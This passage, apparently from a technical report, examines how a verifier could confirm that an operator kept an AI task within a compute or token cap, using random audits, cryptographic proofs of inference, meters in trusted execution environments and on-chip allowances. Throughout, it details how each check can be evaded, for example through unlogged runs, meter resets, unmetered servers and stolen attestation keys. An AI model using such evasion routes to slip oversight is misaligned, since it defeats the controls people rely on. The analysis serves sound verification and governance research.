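Replaying everything a large service does would be expensive, so most proposals check a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The total number of records does not appear in the formula. In Cankaya's example, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records, whether it has a million records or a trillion.

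*IMMACULATE* makes very slow checks practical by running them on only a sample of answers. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer. With each answer, the provider returns a commitment to the logits behind it, much as in CoIn. When the auditor reveals itself and demands proof, the provider recomputes the answer at full precision inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot tamper with, and reports how far the original logits were from the recomputed ones. In the prototype, the recomputation took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference, while recording the logits slowed the service by no more than about 1%.

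*IMMACULATE* assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating less often would not save or make enough money to be worthwhile. Individual audits can therefore be quite weak. Even if each audit has only a 1% chance of detecting a false answer, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the provider.

Random audits work poorly for a cap on a single task, because they rely on the operator cheating many times. Suppose a verifier audits 1% of requests at random and an audit always detects a false one. The chance of catching the operator is about 95% if it falsifies 300 requests (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), under 10% if it falsifies ten, and 1% if it falsifies one. Exceeding a cap may take only one false record, and if the task is dangerous enough, the operator needs to exceed the cap only once.

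An audit can miss a falsified answer even when it checks it. *IMMACULATE* detected between 42% and 99% of the answers that came from a substitute model, depending on the model and the type of question, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from a model running at 8-bit precision. At the 1.3% rate, an operator that falsified 300 requests would have about a 4% chance of being caught if 1% of requests were audited.

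*IMMACULATE* also excludes attacks that increase the provider's computing costs. This makes sense for a study of overcharging and cheap substitutes, but verifying a compute cap requires detecting extra computation.

Penalties could make up for a low chance of detection. If the chance is 1% and the operator keeps its gains, a fine of more than 100 times the gain would make cheating unprofitable on average. That might be enough for a regulator supervising a million capped tasks run by a company, but it would do little to reassure a state that fears one particular run by a rival.

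A verifier checking a single known task can replay every call instead of sampling. Replaying all ten calls in the example's log takes about as much arithmetic as the task did. With either method, the verifier can't check a call that the operator left out of the log.

### How a cryptographic proof of inference works

A proof moves the work from the verifier to the operator. Designs differ, but most follow the same outline.

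1. Before any requests arrive, the operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights, so it can't swap them later.
2. The designers express the model as a relation, a very large set of equations linking the weights, the prompt, every intermediate value and the output. Multiplications and additions become equations directly. Other steps become look-ups in fixed tables.
3. The operator runs the model, keeps the intermediate values and commits to them.
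4. Random numbers, which the operator could not predict when it made its commitments, combine the equations into a few checks. If any equation is false, the combined check almost certainly fails.
5. The operator sends the values needed for those checks, and the verifier confirms that they agree with the commitments and with each other.

An old method for checking matrix multiplication, by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, shows why random checks can take so little computation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the operator claims that Y = WX, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing WX in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers r and compare Yr with W(Xr), which takes three million. If Y is wrong anywhere, the two results will differ for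 almost every choice of r.

With this method the verifier needs W or something derived from it in advance. In *Maverick* (2026), the client uses derived data to check the server's matrix products as the model runs. For a Llama 4 model with about 400 gigabytes of weights, the client stores 3.3 gigabytes, and the server does nothing beyond ordinary inference. A full cryptographic proof applies similar random checks to committed values, so the verifier needs no copy of the weights and can check the result long afterwards. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights or the intermediate values.

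Cryptographic proofs of inference require a great deal of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares the proving times that developers of proof systems report, which range from 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. For the two systems whose developers also report the time for plain inference, proving takes from tens of times to about a thousand times as long.

Rounding causes trouble here too. Most of these systems use equations over whole numbers, and a model whose answers vary between chips is not a fixed function that can be written that way. The usual solution is to convert the model to integer arithmetic and prove the integer version. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions also do nearly as well as the originals on standard tests, at least for the two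 newer Qwen models tested. But the operator has to serve the integer model to its customers as well, because otherwise the proof would cover a different computation from the one that produced the answer.

### Four systems from 2026

The main systems published this year differ so much in what they check that their timings are hard to compare.

| System | Largest or main model tested | Time to prove | Time to verify | What the check covers |
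|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorCommitments, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments* | LLaMA2 | 0.97% of inference time | 0.12% of inference time | Recorded values in selected layers |
| Seal, Then Sample, Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds | 46.3 seconds | 5 of the 163 chunks of one computation |
| Sable, Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | Every step of an integer version of the model |
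| FlashProve-Next, Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next* | Qwen3-0.6B for the full timing | 450.2 seconds | 10.1 milliseconds for one type of proof | A random sample of steps, including hidden ones |

TensorCommitments has low overhead because it checks so little of the computation. The operator commits to the activations in every layer, and the verifier asks to see some of them, choosing the layers that seem to matter most to the output. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment does not show where those values came from. The verifier catches a wrong answer only with some probability, which depends on the layers it picks.

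Lim and Yong apply full proofs to only parts of the computation. The operator divides the run into chunks, commits to the values at every boundary, and then proves the chunks that connect to the prompt and the answer, plus a random selection of the others. In their run with the 70-billion-parameter model, the random selection was three out of 161. If exactly one of those 161 chunks was false, the audit had a 1.9% chance of including it. Reaching 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault, and a single request normally gets one.

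The selection of chunks also has to come from outside the operator's control. If the operator can work out in advance which chunks its commitments will select, it can keep altering the commitments until the selection misses the false chunk. Lim and Yong measured this attack on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

Sable's proof covers the most, including every generated token, the random choices, and the rule that decides when the reply ends, so an operator can't pass off a truncated reply as complete. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Excluding the prompts, the 200,000-token task would need 49 such proofs, which would take about 75 minutes on one chip and cost a little over $3, an affordable amount for an important task.

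Sable's drawback is that its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a proprietary model's weights. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that he compares with his own, hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters, but by default each proof covers only one token. *Maverick* reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to verify it.

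The claim that would matter most for a cap comes from FlashProve-Next, a separate project by Song, an independent researcher. Song says it can prove that an answer came from a proprietary model running in its normal floating-point form, without revealing the weights, the hidden instructions or the hidden reasoning. The provider commits to the complete sequence of tokens, and the proof ties both the visible answer and the reported usage to that sequence.

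Re-running the model with the same seed would address a weakness in CoIn, which cannot detect when an operator has left reasoning tokens out of its record. Each token a model generates depends on the ones before it, so if the operator removed two-thirds of the reasoning, some of the remaining tokens would differ from those the re-run produced.

FlashProve-Next's default settings may still let such a record through. To limit the number of steps it has to check, FlashProve-Next accepts a proof even when steps making up just under half of the computing work, or just under half of the generated tokens, break the rules. In the DiFR experiments, text from the wrong seed still agreed with the right one at 76% to 85% of positions, so at most about a quarter of its tokens were wrong. If a shortened record behaves similarly, it would be well within the tolerance. The provider can choose stricter settings,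 but reducing the tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the computation needed for proving by about 6.6.

Song's measurements do not yet cover a commercial-scale system under these conditions. The 450-second proof was for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A test with a 30-billion-parameter model took 1.49 seconds, but it proved a narrower statement and used public weights.

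All four systems come from preprints that have not been peer reviewed, as do the results on DiFR and on exact replay. The timings are the developers' own. zkGPT is an exception among the proof systems. Qu, Sun and colleagues presented *zkGPT* at USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference, but the system was built for models the size of GPT-2. Review matters more than usual for this kind of work, because a mistake in the equations could let a model that uses less compute pass the check. Lim and Yong warn that their equations for one common operation accept a range of values, and that they have not shown that every value in the range leads to the same output.

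### What a valid proof leaves open

The operator that ran a question ten times and reported only the best attempt could pass these checks too. If a verifier replays that attempt, the tokens will match. If the operator was free to choose the seed, it can also produce a valid proof of that attempt.

Replay and proofs can show that a record of computation is accurate, but not that it is complete. Their designers acknowledge this limit. Lim and Yong write that even full coverage is not "a proof of the amount of physical computation performed". Song describes his statement as being about possession of a valid record of a computation, not about what any particular chip did.

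Controlling the seed helps a little. In Sable, the seed comes from a number the client chooses, so each prompt has exactly one valid reply, and the operator could not substitute a better one from another seed. FlashProve-Next is weaker because the provider also contributes a random number, and Song lists repeated tries with different numbers among the things the system does not prevent.

Even Sable's rule restricts only calls whose prompts were fixed by someone other than the operator. An agent's harness writes most of the agent's prompts, and changing a single word in one of them produces a new valid reply. The operator could try ten wordings, keep the best result and declare only that run. It could also solve the problem on another machine and include a hint in the declared prompt, which a careful verifier might not recognise.

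A declared call can also take more or less computation than its output implies. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The output contains only the accepted tokens, so any calculation based on the length of the text misses the work on rejected drafts. When the operator reuses stored results from an earlier call, it does less work than the text suggests. A proof establishes how much computation a standard way of producing the answer takes. If the cap is in FLOP or energy, the contract or treaty has to specify whether it refers to that standard amount or to what the chips actually used.

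Generating a proof also takes computation. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same tokens. If the cap covers everything the operator's chips do for the task, an honest operator would far exceed it by proving compliance. If the verifier exempts proving from the cap, it allows the operator at least 40 times the task's chip time and has no proof of how the operator uses it.

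## Meters inside attested hardware

Replay and cryptographic proofs both begin with a record that the operator hands over. Another approach is to run the meter on the operator's machine but inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the operator can't alter it. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software is running in the TEE.

TEEs come in two main forms. An enclave, as in Intel's SGX, protects part of a single program. A confidential virtual machine, as in Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, protects a whole simulated computer with its own operating system. With either form, the operator still controls the rest of the machine. The operator decides when the protected software runs and carries every message in and out, but can't read or change the protected memory.

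### How attestation works

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests to operations on language models, from training to chat sessions. The system runs on an Intel processor with TDX and an Nvidia H100, the kind of graphics processor (GPU) that does most of the computing for AI models.

1. The processor has keys that ordinary software cannot read. The manufacturer issues certificates for its attestation keys, so an outsider can recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
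2. When the operator creates the virtual machine, the processor measures its software, which means computing a hash of it. The operator is free to load a doctored version, but the hash will then be different.
3. Whoever requests the work sends a challenge, such as a new random number. The report has to contain this number, so the operator can't reuse a report from an earlier, honest run.
4. The protected software does the work and hashes its inputs and outputs. It puts these hashes into the report, along with the challenge and the name of the operation.
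5. The processor adds an authentication code that only it can compute. A special enclave checks the code and signs the report. The report passes through the operator's software on the way, but any change would make the code invalid.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the software's hash with that of a version it has approved.

The GPU needs its own attestation. The H100 can start in a confidential mode, in which the host assigns it to one virtual machine. The GPU and the virtual machine agree on session keys and encrypt the traffic between them. The GPU also signs a report on its firmware and settings, which the virtual machine includes in its evidence. If the operator had attached an ordinary GPU instead, the evidence would lack this report.

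Chantasantitam and colleagues used a program for analysing security protocols to confirm that an operator who controls the host, the disk and the network can't forge or replay these reports. The result depends on the hardware working as its makers describe.

### From approved software to a verified count

An attestation identifies the software but does not show how much work the software has done. A model server has the same software hash after generating one token as after generating a billion. In PAL*M, the report on a chat session also contains hashes of the model, the prompts and the responses. These hashes tie the conversation to a particular model, much as a cryptographic proof does, but the report does not include the amount of compute used.

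The approved software needs a meter to produce a verified count, and it has to stop when the meter reaches the limit to enforce a cap. For a token cap, this could be quite simple. The serving software adds one to a counter whenever the model generates a token, whether or not the customer will see it, and stops at 200,000. At the end of the task, it signs the total with a key created inside the TEE. The verifier, or an expert it trusts, has to read the source code once to make sure nothing can bypass the counter. After that, the verifier only needs to check that the hash matches.

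Such a meter would catch the operator that made ten attempts of 30,000 tokens each and reported only the best one, because the counter would reach 200,000 during the seventh attempt and the software would stop. The meter can also count hidden reasoning and the rejected drafts from speculative decoding, because the same software handles them. Statistical tests, replay and proofs can't provide this kind of upper bound.

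The bound applies only to one continuous run of the software. A counter held in memory goes back to zero if the operator restarts the virtual machine, and the software hash doesn't change. The operator could also start a second copy with its own allowance of 200,000 tokens. The verifier can tie the cap to one run by requiring the software to create a new signing key each time it starts and to include the public half in its attestation. But the operator might never show the verifier the key from a second run, so the verifier still needs a way to learn about every run.

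### Measuring time on a machine the operator controls

Unlike a token counter, a cap on chip time or elapsed time needs a clock. *S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) showed how difficult it was to measure time inside an SGX enclave. The paper is about function-as-a-service, a kind of cloud computing in which a customer uploads a short program and pays for the resources used by each run, which may last less than a second.

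The operating system can pause an enclave at any point, for any length of time, without the program detecting it. It could also alter the processor's time counter. Intel's software kit had a trusted time function, but the enclave had to send a request outside to use it, and the operating system could delay the reply. An earlier system, VeriCount, measured the time from the start to the end of the run, so a provider could increase the bill by pausing the program.

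Alder and colleagues got around these problems by building their own clock out of a loop of instructions.

1. The enclave runs two threads, or streams of instructions, at the same time. The worker thread runs the customer's program and the timer thread measures how long it runs.
2. The timer repeats a loop that takes a known number of processor cycles. Each completed loop is one tick.
3. The worker places a marker in the area of memory where the processor will save its state if something interrupts it. The timer watches this area using a processor feature that cancels a group of operations if the memory they depend on changes.
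4. When the operating system interrupts the worker, the processor overwrites the marker. This cancels the current tick, and the timer stops counting.
5. The timer edits the worker's saved state so that, when the worker resumes, the first thing it does is put the marker back. The timer can then start counting again.

In tests on five JavaScript programs, the meter added 5.3% to the average running time, or 6.3% with encryption and a signed receipt for the result. The measuring code was about 731 lines, short enough for a careful audit, but the JavaScript interpreter running beside it had about 65,000.

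This meter is designed for billing. Any error makes the reading too low, so Alder and colleagues call it a strict lower bound. Interrupting the timer reduces the provider's income, so they don't treat it as an attack. In one case they describe, the operating system interrupts both threads and resumes the worker first. The meter then doesn't count the worker's time until the timer has resumed and the worker has been interrupted again.

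An operator under a cap would have good reason to do this on purpose. The operator could also interrupt the worker so often that few ticks were ever completed, though the worker would then run more slowly. A meter for a cap must instead count the time whenever it is unclear whether the worker is running. Counting pauses, as VeriCount does, would then be a nuisance to honest operators but wouldn't let a dishonest one hide anything.

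A meter that counts instructions doesn't need a clock. Alder and colleagues describe REM, a system that rewrites a program before it runs so that each block of code begins by adding its instruction count to a running total. Pausing the program doesn't change the total. REM's designers acknowledge that processor cycles would measure effort more accurately, since some instructions take longer than others.

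The difference matters much more for a language model, because a few instructions on the main processor can send the GPU a tiny job or an enormous one. An attested meter could instead calculate the FLOP in each job from the sizes of its matrices and add up the results. Like the token counter, this meter would depend on the verifier checking that every job goes through the metering code.

### What newer clocks change

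On later SGX processors, an enclave can read the time counter directly and detect when its execution has been interrupted. But *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the operating system can still change the counter during the interruption. A separate security chip can supply the time instead, but an attacker can misconfigure some of these chips to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. With a clock running 32.5% slow, a 100-second task would appear to take 67.5 seconds.

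In TriHaRd, enclaves on several machines compare their clocks with each other and with a remote time server. The system works as long as attackers control the operating systems of fewer than half the machines. That may be reasonable when the machines belong to different parties, but an operator under a cap usually controls all of its own machines, so the verifier, or someone it trusts, would have to run more than half of the group.

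Confidential virtual machines have better clocks. Bettinger and colleagues explain that TDX detects when the host has shifted a virtual machine's clock and raises an error as the machine resumes. AMD's SecureTSC feature keeps each virtual machine's clock advancing steadily, whatever the host does to its own settings. A meter can therefore measure the time between the start and end of a task. If the host pauses the virtual machine, the clock should keep going, so the meter will overstate the time the task used, which is a safe error for a cap.

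Elapsed time also gives an upper limit on chip time. If a virtual machine has sole use of two GPUs for an hour, the software inside it can't have used more than two chip-hours. The limit on FLOP is much looser, because we have to assume the chips ran at their rated speed throughout. The meter can't tighten this limit with the GPU's own detailed measurements, since Nvidia disables fine-grained timing and profiling in confidential mode.

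The disadvantage of a confidential virtual machine is that the verifier has to trust a whole operating system as well as the meter. Bettinger and colleagues chose enclaves for TriHaRd because there is less code to audit.

### The Attested Inference Receipt

A meter also needs a standard way to report its results. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format for signed receipts from models running in TEEs. The July 2026 version is an Internet-Draft, a working document rather than a standard, and expires in January 2027. Tsyrulnikov works at Cyntrisec, which wrote the software that implements the format.

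The protected software issues one receipt for each request. The receipt contains hashes of the model, the request, the response and the platform's attestation, as well as a timestamp, a sequence number and the software measurements. Two usage fields record the running time in milliseconds and the peak memory in megabytes. The sample receipt in the draft lists 77 milliseconds and 0 megabytes.

The receipt has no field for tokens, and an operator can't add one because verifiers must reject receipts with unknown fields. The software could instead put a token count in the response itself. The hash of the response and the signature would then both cover the count.

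Tsyrulnikov sorts the fields by how far an outsider can check them. A customer who kept the request and response can recompute their hashes. A verifier can compare the software measurements with the platform's attestation. Running time and peak memory are "self-asserted", supported only by the signature of the software that reported them. That may be enough if the verifier has approved the software and how it measures. On Amazon's Nitro platform, though, the protected software reads the time from the host's clock, so even correctly working software could report a false duration.

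The signing key must belong to the attested software, or an operator could use one program to pass the attestation and another to sign the receipts. The draft requires the software to create the key inside the TEE and include it in the platform's attestation, at least when the receipt is meant to show where the model ran. The verifier must also reject a TEE running in debug mode when it expects a production system. So far, Cyntrisec's software performs all the checks only on Nitro. On TDX, the key and the receipt refer to different attestations, so those receipts don't yet meet the draft's standard.

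Even a valid receipt leaves a good deal unproven:

- The hashes fix the text of the request and the response, but they don't prove that the model produced one from the other.
- The attestation usually dates from when the software started, so it doesn't show when a particular request ran.
- The receipt covers only the main processor's TEE. The verifier has to check the GPU separately.
- The receipts shown to the verifier may not be all the receipts that exist.

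The sequence numbers can reveal some missing receipts. If the operator makes ten attempts and submits only the seventh receipt, the number 7 suggests six earlier calls, but submitting only the first receipt leaves no gap. The operator could also reset the numbering by restarting the software before every attempt. Tsyrulnikov describes the numbers as informational and warns that an unbroken sequence doesn't prove the operator submitted everything.

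An outside log could record when each receipt arrived and stop the operator from withdrawing it later, but it couldn't reveal a receipt that never arrived. Tsyrulnikov suggests adding rules to the log, such as compulsory submission, counters that can only go up, or a list of all the receipts in each session. A meter that keeps one running total for the task would avoid part of this problem, because the last total would include earlier calls even if their receipts were missing.

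### The cost of metering in a TEE

The overhead comes from running the model in protected hardware and from producing the evidence. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the latter on a machine already using TDX. A single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B took 43.3 seconds with attestation and 14.5 without. Hashing, mostly of the 15-gigabyte model, took about 27 of the extra seconds, and producing the attestation took less than one.

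In a session of 50 prompts, attestation increased the total time from 227 to 256 seconds, or about 13%. The paper gives the overhead as about 11% because it divides the added time by the longer total. The overhead per prompt should continue to fall as sessions get longer, because the software hashes the model only once.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured how much confidential mode slows inference on a rented H100 compared with normal mode. With requests arriving at a fixed rate, the time to the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, while total output per second fell by about 15% and 17.5%. (The paper reports the drops in output as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower, confidential figure.) The machine had Secure Boot turned off, so the test did not cover a fully secured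 system.

Newer hardware can lose less throughput. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that well-configured systems lost only about 1% to 3% of their throughput on Nvidia's B200, while standard serving software without special settings lost 30% to 40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in a low figure. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine took.

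Their measurements explain why the results vary so much. Every job that the main processor sends to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, because the commands travel over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of text generation with about 181 such jobs. Sent separately, the jobs took 2,644 microseconds in normal mode and 6,358 in confidential mode. When the software bundled them in advance, they took 2,500 and 2,589. The GPU's calculations took hardly any longer in confidential mode, and its energy use did not rise.

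These overheads are small compared with those of cryptographic proofs. In the H100 test, the Qwen model generated an average of 50.2 tokens per second for each request in normal mode and 43.9 in confidential mode. At those rates, generating 200,000 tokens one after another would take about 66 minutes in normal mode and 76 in confidential mode. Hashing a model of that size might add a minute or two.

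Confidential mode doesn't change how many tokens the model generates and barely affects the arithmetic, so a cap in tokens or FLOP can stay the same when an operator starts using TEEs. A cap in chip time or elapsed time would need an allowance for the slowdown, which might be 2% or 40% depending on the software. If the verifier sets that allowance for a badly configured system, an operator with a well-configured one can use the difference for extra work.

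### Work outside the meter

An attested meter counts only the work that passes through it. The operator can run three attempts under the meter and seven more on an unmetered server. The meter's report will be correct, but it won't include the other seven.

One way to close this gap is to make the model unusable anywhere else. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a release service. Before sending the key to a machine, the service checks the machine's attestation to confirm that it is running the approved software, including the meter. An ordinary server can't pass this check, so it never gets the key and can't run the model.

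S-FaaS uses a similar arrangement for a different purpose. A key distribution enclave creates the keys that protect customers' inputs and sign the usage reports. It gives the private keys only to worker enclaves whose software has a particular hash, which appears in the key enclave's attestation. A customer can therefore check the key enclave alone and rely on it to check the workers, however many there are. A verifier could do the same with a service that releases model keys. The verifier would also need to inspect the service's code, because an operator that could change the list of approved software could add a version without a meter.

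The release service could also handle restarts and extra copies. If the key exists only in a machine's protected memory, the machine loses it on restart and has to request it again. The service would then have a record of how many metered copies had started. It could divide the cap between them, for example by giving five machines 40,000 tokens each, and require a signed count before granting more tokens.

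In S-FaaS as published, worker enclaves save an encrypted copy of their keys on disk, which lets them recover the keys after a restart without contacting the key enclave. That is convenient for a cloud service, but here it would let an operator reset a meter without anyone else finding out.

Key release works only if the operator has no other usable copy of the weights. This is plausible when a cloud company hosts someone else's model, because the owner can encrypt the weights before sending them. It is much less plausible when the operator trained the model, because it could encrypt one copy for the metered machines and keep another. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download another copy.

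A developer could in theory train a model inside attested machines and never let the weights leave unencrypted. Chantasantitam and colleagues show that a TEE can attest to a training run, though they tested this with GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. Their attestation links the finished model to the data and settings that produced it, but it doesn't show whether anyone has copied the weights since. To rule out copying, the verifier would have to approve every program that ever handled the weights, from the training software to the backup software.

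Even if key release perfectly controlled access to one model's weights, the operator could still use other models. As with replay, the operator could do most of the work elsewhere and pass the result to the metered model as a hint. Key release is therefore much better suited to a cap on the use of a particular dangerous model than to a cap on the whole task, which requires the verifier to know about the work done elsewhere too.

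### Trusting the hardware

With an attested meter, the verifier has to trust the companies that make the chips instead of the operator's count. Intel or AMD supplies the processor and the certificates for its keys, and Nvidia does the same for the GPU. A company that could issue a certificate for a false key could make a fake TEE look genuine. A flaw in the processor could also let the host interfere with software that passed every check. Tsyrulnikov lists correct hardware as an assumption of the receipt format, and if that assumption is false, none of the guarantees about the TEE hold.

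How much this matters depends on the parties. A customer checking a cloud provider's meter probably has little reason to suspect Intel of helping the provider cheat. A government might reasonably worry about a rival's meter if the chips came from companies under the rival's jurisdiction. The rival might not want foreign security hardware inside its data centres.

The operator also possesses the machine, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors through physical attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security analysis, including attacks on the connections to memory. They also leave side channels (indirect signals, such as timing, that can reveal a secret key) to other research.

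An operator with a stolen attestation key could produce a validly signed report that the approved meter was running when it wasn't, and the false meter could report any total. The same key would work for every capped task until the manufacturer or the verifier stopped accepting it. This weakens the argument that an attack is too expensive to be worthwhile for a single small task.

Revoking the key would stop later forgeries, but it might not restore the cap. If the operator had used a forged report to obtain the decryption key for the model's weights, it would already have an unprotected copy and could keep running it without a meter even after the revocation.

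## Chip time, hardware counters and proposed on-chip meters

A verifier that trusts nothing on the operator's premises still has its own clock. It can hand over the task, wait for the answer and note how long that took. No chip works faster than its peak rate, so

work ≤ number of chips × peak rate × elapsed time.

Suppose the operator has eight A100s and answers after 60 seconds. The most it can have done is

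8 × (312 × 10^12) × 60 ≈ 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP,

which is about 12 times the 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP in the example of the 200,000-token task. The operator may have kept to the cap, or it may have done the task twelve times over. The clock could settle the matter only if the answer came back within about five seconds.

Most tasks take far longer than that, because a model writes one token at a time and an agent spends much of its time waiting for tools. If an honest run takes an hour on a single A100, the limit is about 94 times the cap.

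The other two terms are harder to establish than the time. The peak rate depends on the number format, since chips process short numbers faster than long ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives an H100's peak rate as 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers. At that rate, eight H100s could do 79 times as many operations in one minute as the task needs. Because these are integer operations, a cap in FLOP has to specify whether they count. A cautious verifier would use the rate for the fastest format in which the model could run.

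A verifier can't tell from elapsed time how many chips an operator is using. An operator that owns 800 A100s and declares only eight has a hundred times the capacity the verifier knows about. Elapsed time does limit the length of a single chain of reasoning, however many chips there are, because each token depends on the one before it. At 50 tokens a second, a chain can't exceed 3,000 tokens in a minute. But the operator can run ten chains in parallel in the same time as one.

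Attested hardware can supply the chip count, but only for one machine. The manufacturer's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes set-ups in which a single confidential virtual machine has exclusive use of up to eight GPUs.

### Chip-hours on the invoice

When an operator rents chips from a cloud company, the company keeps its own records of their use. Ansari lists what cloud companies already collect for billing, fraud detection and planning, including the hardware configuration, the types of chip allocated, the chip-hours consumed, how the chips are networked, and how much power and bandwidth they use. He rates these records "currently deployable", the highest of his four grades of feasibility.

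The cloud company vouches for the chip-hours, and it has fairly good incentives to report them accurately. It charges by the hour, so it loses money if it leaves hours out, and a customer who reads the invoice will object to hours it didn't use. This protection disappears if the operator owns the data centre, and Ansari notes that billing records don't cover an operator's own machines. It also weakens if the cloud company has a stake in the operator's success, since it might then give up a little revenue by leaving hours out.

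Even an accurate record of chip-hours shows only how long an account reserved a chip, not what the chip did in that time. An account that held one A100 from two o'clock until three could have done up to 3,600 peak-seconds of work. If it ran only the capped task, the whole hour is an upper limit for that task. If it also ran other work, the operator has to explain how the hour was divided.

A cloud company could also use its records to enforce a limit. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the cap were set in chip-hours, the provider could end a customer's reservation when it was reached. But each provider can track only the chip-hours used on its own service, so a customer could avoid the cap by using another provider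 as well. This is inconvenient for a training run, the case Egan and Heim had in mind, but easy for a task of 38 peak-seconds.

### Counters already on the chip

A performance counter is a register on a chip that counts events. According to Ansari, who cites a RAND report, the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption, and traffic over NVLink, which connects GPUs to one another, and PCIe, which connects them to the rest of the machine.

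A count of floating-point operations would be valuable for verifying a cap because it covers the work the chip did, including rejected drafts from speculative decoding, discarded answers and hidden reasoning. A cryptographic proof can't show this total. The RAND report suggests adding logic that gives the counter a maximum value set by a licence.

But engineers built these counters to find bugs and slow code, not to resist tampering by the machine's owner. Software on the host starts the count, reads the registers and writes the results to a file. An operator who controls that software can start the count late, stop it early or edit the file. The host can also reset the whole GPU between tasks. Ansari notes that the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces, and he considers them the weakest basis for a meter when the operator is hostile.

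The chip's own firmware is better protected, because recent NVIDIA GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common way around such a check is to replace the firmware and then disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip verifies the signature. An operator would have little need to do this as long as it controls the software that reads the counters.

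The natural remedy is to put that software in a TEE. On NVIDIA's chips, this doesn't work.

### Why confidential mode turns the counters off

NVIDIA's H100 has three modes. The first turns confidential computing off, which leaves the performance counters working but removes the protections. The second turns it fully on and disables all the performance counters. The third, for developers, restores the counters so that programmers can find out why their code is slow.

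NVIDIA turns the counters off in full confidential mode, which exists to protect customers from the machine's owner, because the counters can leak secrets. Someone who can watch memory accesses and instruction counts change from moment to moment may be able to infer what the chip is working on, even if all the data is encrypted.

Accepting developer mode doesn't solve the problem for a verifier, though the GPU's attestation report does show when that mode is on. The sources disagree on how much protection developer mode retains. In its introduction to the H100, NVIDIA describes the security protections as disabled. Nertney and Mandakolathur write in a later white paper that encryption stays on and only the block on the counters is lifted. If the white paper is right, a verifier and an operator might agree to run a capped task in developer mode and accept the risk of leaks, but NVIDIA doesn't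 offer it as a secure mode for real work.

NVIDIA revised the white paper in August 2025 to cover both the H100's generation and the next one, Blackwell, and it describes the counters as disabled in full confidential mode on each. Servers also have a small management computer that lets technicians inspect the hardware remotely and can normally read the performance counters. In confidential mode, the GPU gives it only anonymous information about the health of the card. Red Hat (2026) describes Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as the third to support confidential computing. The white paper doesn't cover Rubin, so it is unclear whether the counters will be available in confidential mode on that generation.

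The conflict between metering a task and keeping it private seems avoidable. Checking a cap requires only one total at the end of the task, whereas an eavesdropper needs detailed readings many times a second. A chip could keep its detailed counters locked and give the attested software only a signed total, which would reveal little beyond the size of the job. None of NVIDIA's three modes does this.

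If NVIDIA added such a total, outsiders would still have to trust NVIDIA about what it included. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct how NVIDIA's confidential computing works because the system is proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect.

### An allowance that runs down

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called "security blocks", across each new AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or data routing, and has its own usage allowance.

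1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a long random number. The chip's owner passes this to an authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of states.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature using a public key built into its wiring, then raises its allowance by a set amount. An old licence won't work again, because it fits only one random number.
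4. Each operation the block performs lowers the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. Petrie proposes so many because an attacker trying to unlock the chip would have to disable most of them without damaging the working circuits next to them.

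Petrie designed the blocks to disable stolen or smuggled chips, and his main concern is the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. But an allowance also suits a cap. The authoriser knows how much it has licensed and the chip can't have done more than that, so nobody has to trust the operator or a report of what the chip did.
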